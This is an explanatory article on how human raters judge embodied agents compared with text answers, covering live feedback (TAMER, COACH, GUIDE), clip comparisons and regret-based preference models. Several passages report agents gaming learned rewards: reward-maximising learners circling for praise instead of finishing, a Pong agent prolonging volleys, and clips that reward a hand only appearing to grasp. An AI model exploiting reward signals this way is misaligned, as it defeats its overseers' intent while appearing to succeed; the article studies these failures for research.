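# How human raters judge the behaviour of embodied agents, compared with single text answers

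## Why judging an episode differs from judging a text answer

An embodied agent is a program that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated space through a robot body or an avatar. It may clear a table, play a video game or fetch things in a simulated house. Its designers can seldom define in code what counts as doing such a task well, so they ask human raters to judge the agent's behaviour, live or from a recording. Designers use these judgements to measure the agent or to train it, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, actions that lead to more numerical reward become more frequent, but the reward comes from people instead of a programmed rule.

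Researchers used human feedback to train moving agents before they used it to train chatbots. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions as it went along, and to experiments in 2017 in which people chose between clips of Atari play. Developers of language models adopted the method from 2019, and found text much simpler to judge.

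### Comparing two text answers

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure for comparing text answers, which produced more than 40,000 comparisons. Two language models answer the same prompt. Three to five raters independently read both answers and pick one of six grades, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or reject the pair because neither answer is valid. They justify their choice in a sentence or two. They may look up facts on the internet but may not consult a language model. The average answer has about 1,700 characters, so a rater can read the pair in a few minutes and reread any line.

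Wang and colleagues then keep the three closest grades for each pair, discard pairs on which even those three differ widely, and average the three grades for each remaining pair. This filter affects any agreement figure computed afterwards. Details vary between projects. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the answer they would rather receive, using a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle.

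A pile of choices cannot by itself score an answer that nobody has rated. For that, developers train a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to score behaviour. With text, they usually take a language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and its answer. The Bradley–Terry model connects those numbers to the raters' choices. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

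P(rater prefers A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that the rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference counts. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B.

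The finished reward model then trains the policy, the learned rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. A language model answering prompts is an unusually simple case. Each episode is one prompt and one answer, as the textbook explains, and the answer does not affect the next prompt. One score covers the whole answer.

### Five minutes in a simulated house

An episode is one complete attempt or interaction, and its trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) used five-minute episodes in a simulated house called the Playhouse. A person gave instructions or asked questions, and the agent replied and moved an avatar through the house. In one episode, the person asked for a tissue roll in the bath tub. When the team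 tested finished agents with live partners, people gave an average of 3.5 instructions per episode.

The team found these episodes too different for a rater to compare two and say which was better. Each had its own room layout, conversation and tasks, and the team likened the choice to one between apples and oranges. The Bradley–Terry formula could still be applied to such choices, but the reward model would partly learn which agent had the easier requests.

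Different models can answer an identical text prompt, but starting two episodes from the same point only partly makes them comparable. A simulator can reproduce a starting point, and the team did recreate saved starting layouts when it trained its agents. But an agent that turns left into the kitchen sees different objects from one that turns right, and a human partner reacts to what the agent does. Two minutes in, the agents may be working on different requests.

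With a real robot, starting each attempt from the same scene takes work. According to *From Rollout to Reset* (2026), early robot benchmarks specify the starting scene, but a person still has to set it up before every attempt. Resetting the scene is the main manual step on the low-cost robot arms of *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026). In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026), which tests policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, operators put the objects back by matching reference photographs.

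Two episodes may not be fairly comparable even when they start from identical positions. *Mulligan* (2026) cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts but, after an unrelated change to the laboratory, in none of 8 from the same starting positions. The experimenters in that study therefore alternated the policies they were comparing within a single session.

Automation removes some of the labour of resetting scenes. In *AutoEval* (2025), a second learned policy resets the scene, and in each of three runs of 50 trials it left a toy eggplant in much the same range of positions. The reset sometimes fails, but a person can remove the affected trials in a minute or two per run. This method produces a similar spread of starting scenes, which is enough to compare success rates over many trials but not to compare individual attempts. *ScaleEvals* (2026) does not reset the scene between attempts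 and uses acrylic barriers to keep the objects within reach.

When a rater judges a single episode instead of comparing two, one yes or no covers every action in it. At an assumed rate of ten actions a second, a five-minute episode contains 3,000 actions. A language model's answer also gets one score for several hundred tokens, but a reader has the whole answer on the page and can check the third sentence without reading the first two. Someone judging a recording must watch all of it, or skip ahead and risk missing an important moment.

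The recording also shows only what the camera captured. Playhouse raters watched from the agent's own viewpoint, so the video would miss anything the avatar knocked over behind its back. Such omissions can mislead training as well as the rater. With a text answer, the rater sees the whole answer, but its claims may be false, which is a good reason to let raters search the web.

A robot that sweeps a cup off the table changes the rest of that attempt and the start of the next one, whereas a rejected text answer leaves nothing to clean up. In *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for learning without a fresh scene before each attempt, robots can leave objects on the floor or out of reach, and a person must then intervene. As the number of resets grew, only the methods that forced a reset in every hopeless scene kept improving. Because of such lasting effects, raters must also decide whether a finished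 task counts as a success if a plate broke on the way, a question that text seldom raises.

A person watching live can also judge an episode before it ends. In some Playhouse sessions a second person, the co-pilot, followed the episode from the agent's viewpoint, took over the avatar when the agent clearly failed, completed the task and then handed control back. The takeover marks precisely when the co-pilot judged that the agent had failed, but it also prevents anyone from finding out whether the agent would have recovered alone.

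### Which moment earned the verdict?

Credit assignment means working out which moments or actions in a longer stretch of behaviour led to the judgement of the whole. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 asked how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it.

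Suppose a robot has two minutes to bring a cup from a shelf to a table. It grasps the cup at second 10, drops it at second 20, searches the floor, picks it up at second 80 and sets it on the table at second 110. The rater marks the episode a success. If training spreads that verdict evenly over the episode, the drop gets as much credit as the final placing, and the robot becomes slightly more likely to drop the next cup. In another attempt, everything goes well until the robot knocks the cup over at second 110. The rater marks this episode a failure, and the same training method penalizes the good grasp along with the mistake.

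Enough verdicts would link drops to failure, as long as attempts with a drop fail more often than attempts without one. People cannot supply millions of verdicts as an automatic checker can, so designers look for ways to get more information from each human judgement.

Asking raters about single moments creates its own problems. If an agent drops a cup and picks it up again, a rater who rewards the second pick-up but ignores the drop gives more reward for dropping and retrieving the cup than for holding on to it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that live reactions always come after a delay and may refer to one moment or to a whole sequence.

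### What comes from length and what from having a body

Much of this also applies to language models that work as agents without bodies, searching the web, running code and editing files over many steps. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the cup problem in search agents, whose runs can stretch to tens or hundreds of tool calls. A failed run may contain many useful searches, yet training on the outcome alone penalises them as heavily as the mistake that caused the failure. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents and long tasks, deliberately excluded robotic manipulation and still found that a single pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as the number of steps grows.

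Long episodes make credit assignment hard. They also give two attempts with the same start time to diverge, and give a person time to intervene. A text agent's second search depends on what its first one returned, much as a robot's next move depends on where a cup rolled.

The remedy is easier to build for text. After each tool call, Tao and colleagues measure how much probability a fixed language model assigns to the known correct answer, given the transcript so far. The call earns credit if the probability rises and loses credit if it falls, so no human has to label the steps. But the method needs a correct answer in words and a transcript that contains the evidence, and a task like carrying a cup doesn't come with either by default when a robot does it.

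The narrow camera view comes from acting in a space. The difficulty of resetting comes from physical objects, since a simulated house can be restored exactly even though the agent in it has a body. Lasting damage is mostly physical too. An engineer can usually restore a text agent's files from a copy, although an email the agent has sent is about as hard to undo as a broken cup.

### The formats of feedback

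Researchers have tried many ways of asking for a judgement under these conditions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that most of them can be described as a person choosing from a set of options, with a higher probability of choosing options that lead to better behaviour. In a Bradley–Terry comparison, the person is shown two options and chooses one. In a demonstration, the options are all the ways the person could have done the task. With a stop button, the options are to halt the robot where it is or let it continue.

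The table lists the formats. A segment is a short stretch cut from a trajectory, which the rater sees as a clip.

| Format | What it asks of the rater | What the judgement covers |
|---|---|---|
| Live signal | Watch the agent act and signal approval or disapproval at once | The last few moments, roughly |
| Comparison | Watch two segments or episodes and choose the better | Each recording as a whole |
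| Mark | Go through a recording and label chosen moments as positive or negative | One moment per mark |
| Success label | Decide yes or no: did the agent do the task? | The whole episode |
| Score | Give a number, such as the share of the task completed | Usually the whole episode |
| Intervention | Keep watching, take control when the agent errs, then hand it back | The moments around the takeover |
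| Demonstration | Perform the task oneself | A new trajectory by the person, not the agent's behaviour |
| Emergency stop | Keep watching and halt the agent before harm occurs | What the agent was about to do |

Projects often collect more than one kind of judgement. In the robot trials of *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), operators gave every attempt a success label and a score for partial progress. The score distinguishes a robot that almost finished from one that never touched the object. The Interactive Agents Team collected marks, takeovers and success labels.

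Feedback formats differ in the skill they require. In *RLHF-Blender*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) distinguish feedback on observed behaviour from feedback in which the person produces new behaviour. Almost anyone can give the first kind for a household task. Producing a demonstration requires suitable controls and some practice with them, and Metz and colleagues warn that people may not manage it at all for some machines that need continuous fine control.

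An emergency stop requires no such skill, and robot operators use stops routinely for safety. Yet *MAVRL* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to learning from them. Designers learn from a stop only that somebody expected trouble, not what the robot should have done instead.

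## Live approval and disapproval signals

In the simplest live systems, the rater presses one key for good and another for bad. The designer has to decide which action each press refers to and how it should affect the agent's next move.

### Which action earned the press

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built their system TAMER on the idea that an attentive rater weighs an action's consequences before pressing a key, so the press can serve as a direct judgement of what the agent has just done. TAMER trains a model to predict the signal a person would give for each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted signal. It ignores the game's own score and, unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, doesn't add up the signals it expects to receive later.

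People press late, however. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds, and they divided each press among the preceding time steps according to the probability that each one had prompted it. If *f*(*x*) is the probability density of a delay of *x* seconds, then a step that began *t*₁ seconds before the press and ended *t*₀ seconds before it receives

credit = ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*, taken from *t*₀ to *t*₁

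and the credits of all the steps add up to 1.

Suppose an agent acts every 0.2 seconds and the rater presses "good" at 10.0 seconds. If all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds are equally likely, the rater is responding to something that happened between 9.2 and 9.8 seconds. The probability that it was a particular 0.2-second step within that window is 0.2/0.6, or one third.

| Time step (seconds) | Delay before the press | Credit |
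|---|---|---|
| 9.0–9.2 | 0.8–1.0 | 0 |
| 9.2–9.4 | 0.6–0.8 | 1/3 |
| 9.4–9.6 | 0.4–0.6 | 1/3 |
| 9.6–9.8 | 0.2–0.4 | 1/3 |
| 9.8–10.0 | 0.0–0.2 | 0 |

If the model predicts signals of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 for the three credited actions, its prediction for the press is their weighted average, 0.3. The press counts as 1, so the error is 0.7, and training raises the predictions for all three actions. If the rater meant to praise only the middle action, its neighbours get undeserved praise, which further presses can correct as long as different actions surround the good one each time. A robot that acts every 33 milliseconds takes about 18 actions in the same window, so each gets less than 6% of the credit.

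Raters of text don't have this problem of reacting late, because the answer they grade has stopped changing. Raters who mark a recording avoid it too, since they can pause. But a person who takes over a robot's controls reacts late for the same reason as a person pressing a key.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two games. In Tetris the agent placed less than one piece per second, so raters could judge each placement separately and the delay in their responses hardly mattered. Nine people trained agents that cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Other programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds and the delay model was necessary. For the first five episodes, agents trained by 19 raters did better than a conventional learner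 tuned for 20 episodes, and after that the two were about level. In these games, human signals mainly made learning faster. The four Mountain Car raters without a computer science background did at least as well as the others. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) later adapted the method to more complex inputs such as images.

### Better or worse than usual

TAMER works best if the same action gets the same signal throughout training. Knox and Stone already suspected that the signal changes, because people expect more from an agent as it improves.

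MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with paid online participants, who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green cells. The researchers scripted all the dog's moves. For two episodes the dog either walked straight through the green cells, took a needlessly long way round them, or took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode every dog took the long way round. Participants responded to each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

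| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean response to the first step of the long way round |
|---|---|
| Crossed the green cells | 9.8 |
| Took the long way round | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 |

People whose dog had behaved badly earlier gave mild praise for the same step that everyone else punished. A model with one fixed signal per action has to average these responses, although each made sense when the person gave it.

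The researchers' alternative, COACH, interprets a signal as an advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current habit:

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Q is the total future reward expected if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and then behaves as usual. V is the total expected if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose crossing the green cells is worth 0, the long way round 6 and the shortest route 10. The long way round then has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always crosses the green cells, since its V is 0, but −4 for a dog that always takes the shortest route, since its V is 10.

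The advantage is 0 for a dog that always takes the long way round, but participants still punished it. On average, they punished it more than the dog that had previously taken a better route, although the difference was not statistically significant. They may have been punishing a lack of progress. Advantage explains why the feedback changes sign, but it only approximates how people give feedback.

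COACH needs no model of the rater. A positive press makes recent actions more likely, a negative press makes them less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the signals equal the advantage, these adjustments move the policy towards a local optimum, one that no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) contains a convergence proof for a variant of the method.

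Advantage also explains why people press less often as training goes on. Once a good action has become the agent's habit, its advantage falls to zero and raters have no reason to praise it. Tired raters would press less too, so the change of sign in the dog experiment is better evidence for this explanation than a falling rate of presses. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) had earlier designed algorithms that treat silence as part of a rater's teaching strategy. TAMER instead skips silent moments because the rater may have stopped paying attention.

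An experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, shows the difference between TAMER and COACH. They first used TAMER to train the robot to stay still near a ball, giving a rapid burst of presses that added up to a large reward. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the rater rewarded it with a single press. Because this reward was smaller than TAMER's estimate for staying still, the estimate dropped below the one for driving forward, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any positive press strengthens the rewarded action.

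COACH learned all five behaviours that the researchers tried on the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but neither of the two that the rater built up from parts. The rater could also choose how far back in time a button press applied. For the ordinary buttons, the weight on earlier actions halved about every half-second. For a special button worth 4 points, it halved about every four minutes, so one press could reward a whole training session. One of the researchers did all the training, with teaching methods that suit COACH, so the trials show what a skilled rater can achieve but give little evidence of how ordinary users would do.

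### Praise as a message, and the loop it creates

Both systems avoid treating a press as a reward to collect. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) investigated what happens when an agent does treat it that way. Their virtual dog started in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner. The other four tiles were garden, which it was supposed to avoid.

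Suppose a teacher uses praise to tell a dog which steps are correct on its way home. Each step along the path towards the house earns 1 point, each step into or within the garden loses 1 point, and leaving the garden for the path earns 1 point. The dog can get home by going up, up, right and right, which earns 4 points and ends the episode. But it could also go up, up, right, down, down and left, which earns 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2 points and brings it back to where it started. It can therefore keep gaining points by circling for ever. Even if the episode lasts only ten steps, one lap followed by the walk home earns 6 points, compared with 4 for going straight home.

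Real people's feedback creates such loops. In the first experiment, 39 participants judged single moves by 24 different dogs on a scale from −1 to 1. Their average responses made the six-step lap worth 1.20 points, and 36 of the 39 gave responses that would reward at least one loop. To test whether people would stop praising the intermediate steps once a dog knew the way, the researchers had 37 people train one dog that was scripted to improve. The lap was still worth 0.67 points on the last day. After a longer run with seven perfect days, the average gain was no longer distinguishable from zero, although people still praised the steps along the path.

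These participants followed the dog's progress well, as COACH requires. Their ratings of its ability correlated with its scripted ability at 0.95 on average. They judged its improvement since the day before much less accurately, with a correlation of 0.44.

Ho and colleagues then replaced the script with real learning algorithms, in three studies of 180 people each. Some algorithms used each signal as evidence of the behaviour the teacher wanted, while others maximised the total reward. Most learners of both kinds came to stay on the path. The first kind usually went on into the house, but the reward maximisers often turned back for more praise and never finished. People did not withdraw the praise that these learners were exploiting. In simulations, the same reward maximisers learned the whole task from a teacher who rewarded only the arrival at the house and punished mistakes, so the task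 was not too hard for them. The two kinds of learner still differed when the researchers presented them as children instead of dogs.

TAMER avoids the six-step loop because its agent chooses each action only by the praise for that action. Another pattern that Ho and colleagues found would still cause it trouble. In their first experiment, 16 of the 39 people rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Such praise gives an agent little reason to prefer one direction over the other, whether or not it plans ahead.

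Scoring single text answers leaves no room for this kind of loop, because the episode is over when the score arrives.

### Continuous scores and a drifting scale

A button press conveys little about how good or bad the behaviour was. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), raters instead hovered a mouse over a scale, which produced a score between −1 and 1 at every step. Fifty adults with no experience of the tasks guided agents in bowling, a treasure hunt in a maze, and hide-and-seek. As each person scored, a neural network learned to predict their scores, and it took over when they stopped after about ten minutes.

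GUIDE adds the human score to the game's own reward and maximises the total over time, the approach that led the virtual dogs to loop. The maze games happen to prevent this because the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 10 for reaching the target. Even full approval only cancels the penalty for a step, so the agent gains nothing by lingering for praise. A game without a step penalty would lack this safeguard.

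To allow for raters' reaction time, Zhang and colleagues moved every score back by one second in the maze games and two in bowling. They chose these delays by trying the games themselves. The delay had been 0.2 seconds for the TurtleBot and just over one second in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to neural networks. A signal at 10.0 seconds would count towards the action at 9.8 seconds with a 0.2-second delay, but towards the action at 8.0 seconds with a two-second delay. Designers have to find the right delay again for each task, and probably for each rater.

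In the two maze games, agents guided by the 15 people who did best on tests of reflexes and spatial reasoning had success rates up to 30% higher than the same algorithm without human help. Human guidance made little difference in bowling. Across all 50 raters, GUIDE beat an updated version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points in the maze games, but the comparison is uneven because GUIDE also received the game's reward, while Deep TAMER learned from human scores alone. It is also unclear how much the rater's abilities matter. Zhang and colleagues report a significant correlation between test results and agent performance, but they give its coefficient as 7.522, which is above the maximum possible value of 1.

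The network that replaces the rater also has trouble if the rater's standards change during a session. Someone may score wandering through the maze at 0.6 in the first minute, when the agent is at least trying, and at −0.2 in the eighth, when it ought to be heading for the treasure. A network that has to reproduce both scores learns something in between. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined the same 50 people's scores and found that a single rater often gave very different scores to similar behaviour. They attribute this to rising expectations. But their plots do not show when each score was given, so they would look much the same if people had simply been careless.

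Pref-GUIDE keeps the order of nearby scores and discards their absolute level. It takes a window of ten consecutive samples, covering five seconds, and compares each sample with every other, which gives 45 pairs. The sample with the higher score is preferred, unless the two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1), in which case the pair counts as a tie. The window then moves forward by one sample. A reward model learns from these pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula, as it would from comparisons of text answers, although no rater compared two options side by side. A drawback is that no pair directly compares behaviour in the first minute with behaviour in the eighth.

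A second version pools the raters. Each of the 50 reward models votes on every pair, and the average vote becomes the label for training a final model, so the label reflects how much the models disagree. If 35 votes go to the first sample, 10 go to the second and 5 are ties, the label is (35 + 2.5) / 50 = 0.75.

Ji and Chen then let the agents continue training without people, for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 in the other games:

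- With the 15 raters who had the best test results, converting each person's scores into comparisons beat GUIDE in all three games.
- With all 50 raters, the same conversion fell slightly below GUIDE in the treasure hunt.
- Voting gave the best results in both groups, and in the two maze games it even beat a detailed reward that experts had written by hand.

Comparisons therefore correct for a rater whose scale drifts, but not for one who isn't paying attention. Voting helps with inattention but takes much more human time, which the learning curves don't show. The final model uses ten minutes from each of 50 people, more than eight hours per maze game, while each GUIDE agent used ten minutes from one person.

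Scores are inconsistent even without time pressure. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded segments and frequently gave different ratings to segments with similar task rewards. Some of the variation may be noise, and some may reflect qualities that the task's reward leaves out.

Fifty raters is a large group for this field. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies of robots that learn from people, and half were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. They also ran a virtual reality experiment in which people gave feedback on how a robot moved around them. One group responded whenever they wanted to, and the other when the system prompted them. Volunteered feedback corresponded better to how safe people said they had felt, which supports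 using a button that raters press only when they choose to. GUIDE's raters choose the score, but the system records one at every step, even when they have nothing to say.

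## Choosing between short clips of movement

Raters who choose the better of two recordings don't have to react in time or keep to one scale for a whole session, as live raters do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this practical for complex agents by showing people clips of one to two seconds. Other researchers had already asked people to compare whole trajectories, and an algorithm from 2012 had used comparisons of segments, though from simulated raters. By using clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the whole-trajectory studies, with less than ten times the human effort.

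### Hundreds of choices instead of a reward formula

The system runs three processes at the same time: the agent acts and learns from the current reward model, a person receives pairs of clips cut from the agent's recent behaviour, and the reward model keeps training on the choices collected so far. The rater can pick the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards every "can't tell". Contractors took three to five seconds per pair.

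The two clips usually start from different situations, a problem the Playhouse episodes also had. It matters less here because every clip shows the same task, and Christiano and colleagues dealt with the remaining differences by telling contractors to pick the clip in which better things happened, judge only events they saw, and ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Contractors were not to favour an Atari player for having more lives left. If the player was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat the clip as average play.

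The first tests used eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop to the right. After 700 choices per task, the agents performed almost as well as agents trained on the programmed reward. But each result with human labels comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers labelled the clips for two of the eight tasks.

Christiano and colleagues also ran the tests with a simulated rater, a program that always picks the clip with the higher programmed reward. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated labels to equally useful. The exception was a legged robot called Ant, for which human labels worked clearly better. The contractors had been told to look first for a robot standing upright, and this guided learning better than the small bonus for uprightness in the programmed reward.

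Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 choices each, were more mixed. Most agents learned a good deal, but many did worse than agents trained on the game's own score. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on people's choices did better than a standard agent with access to the score. The standard agent rarely overtook a car by chance and so had little to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of that game are confusing. They estimate that 5,000 choices cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

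The method is most useful where nobody has a reward formula. The researchers used 900 choices, made in less than an hour, to teach the hopping robot to do backflips and land upright each time. They made the choices themselves, so the result doesn't show how well contractors would have done.

Christiano and colleagues chose a clip length that balanced how much the reward model learned from each comparison against how long raters took to make it. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on, and beyond a certain length their time grew in proportion to the clip. The researchers chose roughly the shortest length at which rating time grew this way, which was 1.5 seconds for the robot tasks and 1.7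 seconds for Atari. In clips this short, the rater can't see where the movement is leading, and a robot hand that only appears to grasp an object gets the same approval as one that holds it.

Raters have to keep judging new clips as an agent improves, because it reaches situations that the early clips didn't show. In one test, the reward model learned only from clips recorded at the start of training. The agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same volley going indefinitely.

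### Adding up what the clip shows

A learning agent needs a reward at every step, but the rater makes only one choice between two clips of up to 60 steps each. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a clip's score *R* is the sum of the scores the reward model gives to each step separately. The sums for the two clips go into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the scores of two text answers. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers one clip never exceeds 95%, however much the sums differ.

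Under this formula, a good moment counts the same whether it comes early or late in the clip, and nothing outside the clip counts. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object to ignoring what lies outside the clip. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car on course for a crash steers away and only scrapes the wall. The scrape is the only damage in either clip, so the sum favours the first, though most people would presumably choose the second. A poor decision can also get a high total through luck, as in a clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket.

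### Judging decisions by regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret instead, meaning how much worse a stretch of behaviour was than the best that could have been done from the same starting point. This is close to the advantage that COACH uses, but the standard is the best possible behaviour instead of the agent's current habit, and the sign is reversed, so that 0 is perfect and larger numbers are worse. When every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a whole clip is

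regret = V\*(start) − [*R* + V\*(end)]

where V\*(start) and V\*(end) are the highest totals the agent could still collect from the clip's first and last situations.

For example, an agent might start 10 steps from its goal and receive a reward of −1 for each step, so its best possible return is −10. One clip shows the agent taking three steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking three steps away.

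| | Three steps towards the goal | Three steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Reward within the clip | −3 | −3 |
| Distance to the goal at the end | 7 | 13 |
| Best total still possible | −7 | −13 |
| Regret | −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0 | −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6 |

Each step away wastes two steps, the step itself and the one needed to undo it, so three such steps give a regret of 6.

The sums are equal, so the summed-reward model predicts that raters will split evenly, since 1 / (1 + e⁰) = 50%. The regret model puts the two regrets into the same formula with the signs reversed, so that raters are more likely to choose the clip with less regret. It predicts a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁶), or 99.75%, that a rater will choose the clip that approaches the goal.

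The regret model's prediction depends on the scale of the rewards. If the penalty per step were 0.1 instead of 1, the regrets would be 0 and 0.6 and the prediction would fall to about 65%, while the summed-reward model would still predict 50%. Knox and colleagues therefore fitted the scale to the data before comparing the two models.

A deeper problem with summing rewards is that adding the same amount to every step can reverse what the agent ought to do without ever changing the summed-reward model's predictions for clips of equal length. If each step in the example had a reward of 1 instead of -1, both clips would total 3 and the model would again predict 50%, but the agent would now do best by never reaching the goal. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by giving every episode a fixed length, though they did so because an early ending would have given the agent information about the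 task that didn't come from raters. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices are enough to work out the best behaviour if raters choose by regret, but not always if they choose by summed reward.

None of this causes much trouble for single text answers, because both answers start from the same prompt and end the episode. The starting values cancel, and the end values are zero because no reward remains to be collected. The two models therefore make identical predictions.

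### Which account fits real choices?

Knox and colleagues studied how people choose by teaching online participants a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Ordinary road cost $1 a cell and brick road $2, coins added $1, and roadblocks cost another $1. Participants first drove the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the game or preferred hitting the sheep, which left 1,812 choices by 50 people.

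Each model's predictions were scored with the penalty used to train reward models, so lower is better. Guessing 50% every time gives 0.69, while the summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. This means the summed-reward model typically gave the clip people chose a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. Regret therefore fits better but leaves most of the variation unexplained. A second test supports regret more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the clip that left the van better placed than it had been at the start.

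Reward models based on regret also produced better agents from small amounts of data. When Knox and colleagues divided the choices into sets of about 90 or fewer, these models led to near-optimal driving more often than models based on summed reward. With larger sets both kinds succeeded, though regret usually did slightly better. The setup favoured summed reward, because the researchers had collected a second batch of choices purely to improve its results. Without that batch, the agents trained with summed reward drove worse than a van moving at random.

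They had also designed the game so that the best route was hard to see from most positions, which should count against a theory that expects people to recognise good decisions. But participants knew the exact value of everything in the game, while somebody watching a robot fold a shirt has no such information and may have only a vague idea of the best next movement.

### Changing the rater instead of the formula

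Because the usual formula fits people's choices badly, a designer can change the formula or try to change how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports several experiments on the second option, most of them using the delivery game. In each, the researchers steered one group towards choosing by summed reward and another towards choosing by regret, and compared both with a control group.

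| What the researchers changed | People per group | Moved choices towards summed reward? | Moved choices towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's total or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, then tested another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

Displaying the numbers worked even though nobody told participants to use them. Designers can't use this method in practice, because anyone who could calculate the numbers would already have the reward that the raters are supposed to supply. Training is practical, but regret is tiring to work out. Among people who went on to learn a new game about a spaceship, those who had learned to calculate regret in the delivery game reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards.

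Teaching regret also had less room to improve how well people's choices fitted it. In the spaceship game, untrained people's choices already matched regret more closely than summed reward matched the choices of people trained to use it.

Rewording the question is easy and may change which path people choose. Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved people slightly towards summed reward, while asking which reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. The researchers then added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could turn out badly. The decision-making question again had no significant effect, but "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which they had written to encourage a third way of judging, moved people significantly towards regret. Each group had only nine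 or ten people, so these results are a reason to pilot the wording but don't establish which wording to use.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only what they saw happen in the clip, which is close to asking about immediate outcomes. The contractors may therefore have added up visible events more faithfully than people would without that instruction.

Choices that match the summed-reward formula more closely don't guarantee a better agent. Training people to compare clips from the delivery game by summed reward made their choices fit the formula, but reward models learned from those choices did worse than models learned from untrained people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this happened because summed reward can't determine the right behaviour. They tested only in grid worlds and leave robots to later research.

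In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to compare clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window, with each clip's summed reward displayed above it. The volunteers made 400 choices in each training run. In the comparisons shown as illustrations, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. Cao and colleagues don't report how often this happened overall, so these examples may be unusual.

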